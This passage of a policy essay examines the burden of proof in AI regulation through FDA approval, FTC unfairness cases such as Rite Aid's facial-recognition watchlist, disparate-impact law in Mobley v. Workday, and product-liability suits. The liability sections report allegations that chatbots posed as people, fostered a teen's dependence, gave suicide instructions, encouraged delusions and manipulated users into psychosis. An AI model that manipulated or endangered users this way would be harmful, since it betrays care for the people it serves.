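The Wingspread statement places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity" without specifying what the proponent must prove. According to SEHN, the organisers wrote in their introduction to the statement that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness". *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), the policy of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, also asks for proof of "harmlessness". The AI groups ask for almost the same thing when they call for proof that systems are "not harmful".

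The AI groups also shared the environmentalists' objection to who bears the burden of proof. A handbook on precaution posted by California's environmental agency (CalEPA, 2016) criticizes treating the makers of dangerous products as "innocent until proven guilty". The AI groups objected to rules that put the burden on "those who have already suffered harm".

The Wingspread rule applies when an activity "raises threats of harm", so somebody first has to point to a threat. The AI groups presumed that every large-scale model and automated decision system poses one. Their third principle binds only companies, while Wingspread's covers any proponent of an activity, including a police force that writes its own software. The Wingspread participants wanted the people affected to share in the decision, whereas the AI groups would give them documents and a way to complain, but no part in the approval.

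### AI Now's second look

A year later, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reported on a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists. When asked whether the country needed an FDA for AI, many answered "No, at least not in that exact form."

They thought the FDA had the most power just before a drug reaches the market, when the company cannot sell it without the agency's consent. Congress created that power in response to disasters, requiring proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the morning-sickness drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. These rules also produced knowledge, because companies had to study drugs they had previously sold without understanding.

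Proof of effectiveness is the part of drug law that AI rules most often leave out. The FDA and the drug company agree in advance on an "end point", a measurable result that counts as success, such as lower blood pressure. If the real outcome would take too long to observe, they may accept a substitute, such as a shrinking tumour. The AI Now Institute argued that a regulator can't weigh an AI product's risks without similar evidence of its benefits.

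Its researchers also noticed that a patient who takes a drug experiences both the cure and the side effects, whereas when an employer buys a screening tool, the applicants suffer from its mistakes. A test of whether the tool "works" therefore has to specify whom it works for.

They were most doubtful about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Nobody knows all the uses of such a model in advance, so listing its possible harms might be "intractable". They suggested that makers at least document the training data, and that banking rules on systemic risk might be a better guide. This narrowed the 2023 proposal, which had included general-purpose language models among the products whose harms companies would have to "provably" account for before release.

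Others were more hopeful. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) looked to the FDA for lessons about foundation models themselves. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky also called for such an agency. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so people on both sides of the argument over AI catastrophe have asked for rules like those for drugs.

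### Proving a negative

Some negative claims can be proved, although opponents of reversing the burden of proof often say that none can. For example, an auditor who checks every applicant from last year can prove that a hiring tool did not select women at less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. Such a proof is possible when the claim is limited to a specific harm, tolerance and set of cases.

A general-purpose model has no fixed set of cases to test, so testers can only sample. If a model fails at rate r, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). That chance drops to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

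A chatbot that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.03 per cent. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. The rate could be higher if the tests do not resemble real use, and people who want to misuse a model will look for the questions the testers missed.

Drug trials face the same statistical limit. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in 1,000. The FDA requires that a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks for a stated use, and it keeps monitoring the drug after approval. It does not require drugs to be harmless, which would rule out chemotherapy. A company could meet that kind of standard for a hiring tool or a medical scanner. Nobody could meet the third principle if regulators read it literally, but the groups' own list of duties supports the milder reading.

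The groups did not say how convincing the proof must be. The pause letter's signatories wanted proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, while American drug law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. The formula for weighing errors gives one way to set the standard. Suppose a missed harm from a hiring tool is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the evidence threshold 10 per cent. Suppose also that, before any tests, experts put the chance of serious bias at 30 per cent. Under the reversed burden, the company must bring that estimate below 10 per cent or keep the tool off the market. If the regulator had to prove harm instead, the untested tool would go on sale.

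If a program sorts holiday photographs, and a missed harm is no worse than a false alarm, the threshold for restricting it rises to 50 per cent. The same 30 per cent estimate would then not justify any restriction. Reversing the burden of proof makes sense for the hiring tool but not for the photo sorter, which is a reason to limit it to products that can do serious damage.

Drug regulators have a similar problem with uniform standards. The usual trial design gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of approval. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, based on the severity of each disease. They concluded that a 24 to 28 per cent chance would be better for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

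### What drug approval cost in delay

Caution about drugs has also led to deaths. In 1973 William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many new drugs had reached British patients first, a delay that became known as the drug lag. That year the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced annually in the United States had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Part of the fall had other causes, since drug research became less productive in Britain as well.

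Beta blockers show the harm of both delaying a useful drug and allowing a dangerous one. European trials in the mid-1970s suggested that these drugs prevented deaths after a heart attack, but the FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981. The delay probably cost many lives. Yet practolol, which was used in those trials, damaged British patients' eyes and blinded some of them, and it never went on sale in the United States. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but there were only 17 known cases in the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had withheld approval and the company had only given samples to doctors.

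A better estimate comes from the period after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the extra speed had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe had taken away at most 56,000. This is good evidence that the earlier delays did more harm than good, but not evidence against requiring proof, because companies still had to prove their drugs safe and effective and the main change was faster review.

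Fees from drug companies now pay for most of the FDA's work on drugs, and AI Now Institute objects that the agency must report to the companies on how it spends their money. But without enough money for staff, an AI regulator would either build up a queue or approve products without reading the evidence. The FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the American enforcement on AI, had $430 million in 2023. Queues would be longer if companies needed approval for each significant update, as drug makers do.

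The harm from a delay would depend on the product. People could die if a program that detects cancer early were held back, while delaying a CV scanner would mostly slow recruiters down.

### The industry's objections

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two advocates of light regulation whom the AI Now Institute quotes, said AI licensing and approval would lead to "technological stagnation" and endanger American leadership. The AI Now Institute replied that the process need not be onerous, because regulators could fit the end points to each product, and that companies had yet to show the benefits that a delay would supposedly destroy. The first reply is convincing for products with a stated use. The second is partly unfair, because a company can't show large benefits from a product it isn't allowed to release, although it could show some in a monitored trial.

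Companies also say that only they have the expertise to test their systems. Expertise is a reason for them to produce evidence, but it doesn't make them good judges of it. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* cites the record of their 2023 promises to the White House. A year later, they could list the tests they had run but could not show that the tests had reduced any risk. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

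Reversing the burden of proof might also protect the largest companies, which can afford the paperwork. The AI Now Institute concedes that the FDA's hurdles have limited competition among drug makers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. The zero-trust groups had similarly objected that audits overburdened small businesses. They preferred clear bans, which are cheap to obey, but complying with their third principle would be expensive.

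### From safe products to corporate power

In *Artificial Power*, AI Now's survey of the industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) kept a "zero trust" agenda as one of five priorities. They wanted rules covering a system's whole life and an end to companies "grading their own homework". In the final chapter, they call for companies to submit to independent testing throughout that period. AI Now's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* repeats the call for testing before release and warns that weak federal rules could be as harmful as none.

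Independent testing removes a weakness of drug approval, in which companies run the trials of their own products. But unlike the 2023 principle, a call for testing doesn't settle who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

Brennan and colleagues also thought it was a mistake to focus on "whether one AI system or application is good or bad". They asked instead whether OpenAI's unaccountable power was good for society. They would still object if a company proved every product safe, much as Brian Hofer objected to facial recognition even when it worked. Safety approval does not address their objection to unaccountable power, so their other priorities include organising workers.

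They gave less weight to the makers' warnings than the zero-trust groups had in 2023. They wrote that the people most vocal about existential risk had done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. In November 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, still distinguished real safety concerns from what the institute called "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and she recommended established methods of risk assessment.

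AI Now has meanwhile put more effort into local campaigns. Amba Kak, its co-executive director, says in AI Now's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that government policy will not work unless people build power "from below". In April 2026 AI Now published a toolkit to help state and local governments stop the expansion of data centres. A council can refuse a building permit before construction starts, giving it some of the FDA's leverage over drugs. However, the permit decision doesn't address the safety of the models that will run there.

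## Using existing civil-rights and consumer law

The zero-trust groups' first principle was to enforce existing laws, which four US agencies had promised to do four months earlier. In April 2023 the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues), which says that existing legal powers apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". Lina Khan, then FTC chair and one of the four signatories, said in an FTC press release, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

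The four federal agencies' statement on automated systems created no new duties, and a note at the end says that nobody can enforce it. In *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023), the law firm WilmerHale found nothing new in the statement and took it as a tacit admission that a comprehensive AI law was unlikely soon. EPIC still welcomed the agencies' promise to apply existing law to these systems.

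The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they could not excuse an unlawful credit decision by saying that their technology was too complex or opaque to explain. The FTC warned that a company might break the law if it used AI before taking steps to assess and reduce the risks. The FTC's position is close to a duty to carry out an impact assessment, based on a statute from 1914.

### The unfairness test

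The FTC's warning relies on its power to stop unfair business practices. Under the U.S. Code, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers";
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Congress added this test in 1994, drawing largely on a letter the FTC had sent to two senators in 1980. The commissioners wrote that they were not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms", but added in a footnote that a small harm to many people, or "a significant risk of concrete harm", could be enough. One of their examples was a company that gave away razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them, which the FTC could act against before any child was cut. Emotional distress would not ordinarily be enough.

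The test includes most of what is needed to weigh the risk of wrongly allowing a practice against the risk of wrongly restricting it. "Likely" refers to the probability of harm, "substantial injury" to the harm that would result if regulators failed to act, and the benefits to what would be lost if they restricted the practice by mistake. The commissioners also promised to consider the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

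Lawyers disagree about whether a grave injury can make up for a low probability, as it can in the formula. The FTC decided that it can in its case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory that had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network. Nobody had shown that any patient suffered as a result, but the commissioners held in 2016 that a significant risk was enough. A federal appeals court suspended their order that year because it doubted that "likely" could cover something improbable. In 2018 it threw out the order for being too vague, so the dispute over "likely" remains open. On the court's 2016 reading, the unfairness test is of little use against an improbable but enormous disaster.

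### Disparate impact in three steps

Civil-rights law uses a different standard, called disparate impact. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, a North Carolina company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The court held that this was illegal even without an intention to discriminate. Congress wrote the standard into the employment statute in 1991, and New York City's hiring audits are based on it.

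Suppose an employer's screening program passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The case would go as follows.

1. The women must show that the program causes the gap. Their selection rate is 40 ÷ 60, or 67 per cent, of the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a figure below 80 per cent is generally evidence of disparate impact. The program would have to pass 48 women to reach it.
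2. The burden of proof then moves to the employer, who must show that the program's criteria are related to the job and necessary for the business. A study showing that people with higher scores do better work would help.
3. If the employer succeeds, the women can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap, and that the employer refuses to use it.

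The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, so courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Suppose a program passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If men and women were equally likely to pass, a gap at least that large would arise about once in 200 times. If the program passed six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The rule can also miss real differences. An employer that passes 60 per cent of 10,000 men and 57 per cent of 10,000 women easily satisfies it, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 300 people.

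Sweden's 1973 chemicals law also shifted the burden of proof, but on suspicion alone. In a disparate-impact case, applicants have usually lost jobs before the burden shifts. The employer also has less to prove, since it can justify a gap in hiring rates without eliminating it. The test's main advantage for applicants is that they don't have to explain how the software reached its results or what its designers intended.

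Opponents say that the rule pushes employers to hire by race or sex to avoid statistical gaps between groups. Step two partly answers this objection, because an employer with a good reason for its hiring method may keep using it despite a gap. But studies that prove a method's value cost money, and a small firm might find it cheaper to adjust its hiring to close the gap.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

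The FTC's best-known case about AI and unfairness is against Rite Aid, which used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from October 2012 to July 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts or other trouble. Rite Aid did not tell customers. The facts below come from the FTC's complaint, which Rite Aid settled in December 2023 without admitting or denying the charges (Fortune, 2023).

Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were low-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software matched a customer's face to the list, an employee got a phone alert. Employees were usually told to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

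The software produced thousands of false matches. According to the FTC, a single picture generated more than 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, led to more than 1,000 alerts over the following months, 99 per cent of them around Los Angeles.

*Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023) describes what happened to some Rite Aid customers after the company's facial recognition system flagged them. An employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so upset. Staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture later described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Other people had to leave without their medicines. False matches were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones,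 and Rite Aid was more likely to install the system in areas where white people were not the largest group.

Rite Aid could have discovered much of this with little effort. It never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, although the supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It then hired a second supplier without asking for test results, and did not track how often alerts were wrong. An internal presentation on expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

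The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) accurately describes the ban as a moratorium, since it had an end date. To use any similar system afterwards, Rite Aid would need solid proof of its accuracy. It would also have to test the system every year in realistic conditions and shut it down if it could not control the risks. The FTC thus reversed the burden of proof for one company, as Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC wanted to do for the whole industry.

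Bedoya wanted other companies to treat these terms as a minimum. He argued that the FTC Act already requires any company that automates important decisions about people to look for foreseeable harms and prevent them. He said that "many technologies should never be deployed in the first place" and asked legislators to write stronger protections. Like Brian Hofer in San Francisco, he didn't think accuracy alone would make a technology acceptable.

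The halt did not end any current use of the technology when it was announced. Rite Aid told The Record that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. A Reuters investigation had prompted that decision. The company was already bankrupt in 2023, and it closed its last shops in 2025.

The shoppers also received no money. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, because penalties apply mainly to violations of an earlier order or a specific rule. It had accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 order on data security, but the settlement required no payment. A company that expects this treatment has little financial reason to test its software early. The settlement is mainly useful as a warning about what the FTC considers reasonable.

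### Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants can sue without waiting for an agency to act. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which he took as a sign that no person had read his application.

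Workday replied that its customers, not Workday, decide whom to hire. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to revise it. In July she rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency, but let him argue that it was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In her view, a program that recommends some candidates and rejects others does part of the employer's job, unlike one that only sorts applications by rules the employer has set. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose and allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue.

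In May 2025 Lin let Mobley and four other plaintiffs notify people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 that they could join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 she expanded the group to include applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had since bought.

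These rulings settle who may be sued and who may join the case, but not whether the software discriminates. To prove that it does, the plaintiffs need records from Workday and its customers. The age claim is also harder to win than a race or sex claim. An employer can defend a gap between age groups by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and some federal appeals courts do not let job applicants bring age claims based on such a gap.

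If Mobley's theory succeeds, it could have a larger effect than a case against any single employer. A hiring manager's prejudice affects only the people who apply to one office, while a supplier may sell the same program to thousands of companies. The supplier would be legally responsible for the program's results, and one good test before release could prevent the same mistake at all of those companies.

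### What changed in 2025

All four agencies changed course after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. In April he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority. According to the order, the disparate-impact rule makes employers presume discrimination from any imbalance and practically requires them to consider race. The order cannot repeal the 1991 statute, so private suits such as Mobley's continue, but it removed most federal help.

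| Agency | By April 2023 | From 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC | Warned companies to assess AI's risks before using it | Cancelled its order against Rytr; still pursues false claims about AI |
| EEOC | Published guidance on AI and hiring | Took AI guidance off its website; moved to close disparate-impact complaints |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Told lenders that complexity is no excuse | Withdrew 67 guidance documents at once |
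| Justice Department | Backed tenants who challenged screening software | Repealed its own disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money |

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, among other things. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its users the means to deceive people, and noted that some had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering the review service. According to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*, the FTC announced five AI cases together, and this was the only one on which the commissioners split, voting three to two.

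On 22 December 2025 the two remaining commissioners cancelled the settlement. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review, and so had not shown that any injury was likely. Chairman Andrew Ferguson, one of the two, had dissented in 2024, arguing that the complaint's reasoning would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers, since people might use those for fraud.

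Ferguson's objection is strong. The FTC had no documented harm, and it banned a service with some honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. Rytr's defenders could also cite the 1980 letter's exclusion of speculative harms. However, a fake review works only if readers can't recognise it, so investigators might never find one to cite, and honest customers would have lost very little without the service. Bradford Hill would probably have accepted fairly slight evidence for such a light restriction. The law may require more, but the earlier commissioners thought they were applying the same law, and replacing two or three people reversed the result.

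The reversal was unusual, because the FTC rarely reopens a settlement unless the company asks. It followed the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to review its past orders and try to cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the FTC is retreating from cases about what AI products can do but still punishes companies that lie about it. The agency therefore still protects buyers misled by advertisements, but it is less clear that it protects people whom a product misjudges.

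### States, private suits and a new federal inquiry

State attorneys general have taken over some of this work. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Its lending model had considered the loan default rate at each applicant's college, which she alleged put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. In 2023 Bedoya had complained of a similar practice, in which a lender charged graduates of historically Black colleges more.

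Private suits can win changes to a company's practices as well as money. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was refused a flat after the company SafeRent gave her a low score, although she had a housing voucher and years of good references. Hers was the tenants' case that the Justice Department had backed. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about 2.3 million dollars and agreed not to score applicants with vouchers for five years unless independent experts had validated the method. Like the Rite Aid settlement, this halted an existing practice and required evidence from the company before it could resume.

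Federal officials have also tried to limit the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump's December 2025 executive order then told officials to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous AI laws", putting much of an estimated 21 billion dollars in doubt. Massachusetts relied on older, general consumer-protection and lending law, which is harder to attack as an AI law than Colorado's act was. That advantage may not last, because the April order on disparate impact had also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

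On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The investigation is not an accusation, and it doesn't show that the FTC would now accept the kind of argument it rejected in Rytr. A case based on something like the Hugging Face break-in would at least start from a recorded event, though the agency would still have to show actual or likely injury to consumers.

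A case based on the risk of human extinction would be much harder to make. The 1980 letter would allow it only if the risk were significant and concrete. The commissioners also mentioned rejecting a petition for a rule on disclosing aerosol propellants because bodies with more suitable expertise were already studying whether fluorocarbons were safe. A future commission could reject a case about runaway AI for the same reason.

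### Is enforcement faster than a new law?

Khan and EPIC's lawyers can point out that agencies can already open cases under existing statutes, whereas Congress has still not passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act and Colorado's 2024 act never took effect.

But cases that start quickly can still take years to finish. The FTC settled with Rite Aid 11 years after the first cameras went in. By the end of 2026, Mobley's suit will be nearly four years old. Simple cases go faster. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, in May 2022 because its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Fifteen months later, the company settled for $365,000. The programmers had written the age limits into the software, so nobody had to analyse a complicated model.

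That case depended on luck, because it arose when an applicant whom the software had rejected applied again with a later date of birth and the company offered her an interview. Few people try this. An applicant normally has to complain to the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 in most states, so someone who learns only years later that a program ranked them may be too late. Rite Aid made discovery harder by telling staff not to mention the cameras to customers or the press. Bedoya wrote that algorithmic unfairness hurts people "invisibly and at scale".

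An agency can demand records that no applicant could obtain, but only if its leaders have the political will to look. When an agency withdraws, the remaining cases come from people who already suspect they were harmed, and they may not be the ones the software harms most.

Courts offer partial protection because judges must still apply the 1991 statute whatever the president's priorities. Notice requirements would help more. They don't make a system safer, but without them most victims of a biased program have no reason to call a lawyer. The Rite Aid settlement required the company to tell people when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them because of a match, and Colorado's replacement law will require something similar for important decisions, if it takes effect.

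## Holding developers liable

DAIR wanted the builders of AI systems to be accountable for what their products produce. Courts can hold them accountable through tort law, which requires people to pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. The FTC may act when an injury is only likely, but a person who sues for damages must normally have already suffered one. Liability can still work as a precaution, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them.

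### How the threat of a lawsuit works

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand ruled on who was at fault when a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with nobody aboard. He reasoned that an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage. A company can make the same comparison before anything goes wrong.

Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users, and each user has a one in ten million chance per year of being seriously injured because of it. The company should expect two injuries a year. If each causes $5 million of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year and prevents half the injuries would avoid $5 million of that damage, so a company that has to pay for every injury will buy it.

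But victims have to prove in court that the product caused their injury, usually to the standard of "more likely than not". If only one in five can, the company has less financial reason to prevent injuries.

| What the company pays for | Expected cost without safeguard | With safeguard | Saving | Buys it for $3 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every injury | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
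| One injury in five | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| No injuries | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

The safeguard pays for itself only if at least 60 per cent of victims win their lawsuits. A court could restore the incentive to adopt it by making the company pay five times the damage whenever it loses, but American courts mostly reserve extra damages for malice or recklessness.

The choice of liability rule also matters. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to look for safeguards that no judge would have thought to require. The two rules overlap in practice, because American courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one.

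The court requires proof of harm, but only after the injury. The company has to decide before then whether to take precautions, when it has only a probability. In the example, a chance of one in ten million per user is enough to make it act. A rule that demands proof of harm can therefore lead a company to take care before anyone is harmed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters from fiction and real life. He became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app posed as a person, drew children into dependence and lacked proper safeguards.

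In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the companies asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway let most of it continue in a May 2025 order. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she was deciding only whether they would justify a claim.

Character.AI argued that it could not be strictly liable for a defective product because software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims came from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. Garcia's main complaint was that the characters behaved like people,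 and although that behavior is a design choice, it reaches users as words.

The companies' other main defence was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The companies had compared their chatbots to video-game characters, which the Supreme Court protects, without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" deserve the same treatment. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and argues that courts have blocked similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. The objection is serious because a company that must pay for harmful words may suppress many harmless ones.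 But the order left the question open, and a ban on posing as a real person would restrict much less speech than a ban on discussing a subject.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google employees had built the underlying model, and that Google later supplied computing services the app could not have existed without. Conway held that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for helping Character.AI do wrong.

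The second claim required Google to have actually known that the product was defective. According to the complaint, Google refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders. Google employees had warned, quoting Bender and Gebru's "Stochastic Parrots" paper, that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. Four years later, this general warning about a possible harm became part of the evidence of what Google knew. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the judge could not yet consider what Google had done since 2021 to correct the problem.

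Using a company's own research against it could also discourage such research. Strict liability avoids this problem, because a company that pays damages whether or not it knew of a defect gains nothing by staying ignorant.

Garcia's case did not reach a jury. On 7 January 2026 Garcia and the families in four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the terms were not available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. In February the settlement was still pending while two sets of lawyers argued over fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies,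 Inc. et al*.

A settlement can still deter other companies, but it leaves the public without a finding about what happened. No appeal court will now review Conway's rulings on products and speech, and other judges need not follow them. One parent who was suing over a chatbot told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that families needed "clear liability" and court cases open to public scrutiny. The parent did not think liability was enough, and also asked for independent certification of AI products before release.

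### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave their son detailed instructions, and that the company put profit before safety and failed to warn parents.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that his "misuse" of the chatbot had caused or contributed to the harm, because its terms forbid users from asking for advice about suicide. The company also cited evidence that his difficulties had begun years before he used ChatGPT. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who replied that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".

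American law generally holds manufacturers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. OpenAI's terms make its misuse defence harder, since a company that bans asking for such advice must have expected some users to ask. Its argument about cause is stronger, because suicide rarely has a single cause and a jury would have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a young person's life. The family needs to show that ChatGPT was a substantial cause, though not the only one.

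Unlike a job applicant rejected by a program, the plaintiffs in these suits have the advantage of a transcript. But OpenAI says the Raine family quoted selectively, and the full logs are under seal.

Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. One of the later cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. His estate and hers sued separately. OpenAI tried to use the mother's suit to end the son's, but a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused in April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that encouraging self-harm and encouraging harm to someone else are different questions. The death of Soelberg's mother also shows that a chatbot may injure people who never used it and so never accepted its terms of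 service. A California state court has combined her estate's suit with a dozen others.

Later suits allege other kinds of injury. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs in several of these cases, announced three more. Two of the new plaintiffs say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT brought on psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). None of the suits against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict.

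The third October suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say that he had no history of mental illness, and that a police investigation named long philosophical conversations with an AI as a contributing factor. They want damages. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they also want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until its safety has been independently verified. This second request is for a moratorium with the burden of proof on the company, much like the FTC's terms for Rite Aid. If a court granted it, the ruling would also protect children whom ChatGPT has not yet harmed.

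Both companies changed their products while lawsuits were pending. In autumn 2025 Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors, though a month later it relaxed some of its other limits on mental-health conversations. This is some evidence that liability makes companies more careful, but both companies were also facing regulators, legislators and bad publicity.

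### When the company cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Kentucky and Pennsylvania had sued the company that year. But the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month because staff and computing cost far more than it earned, so it might have failed even without the lawsuits.

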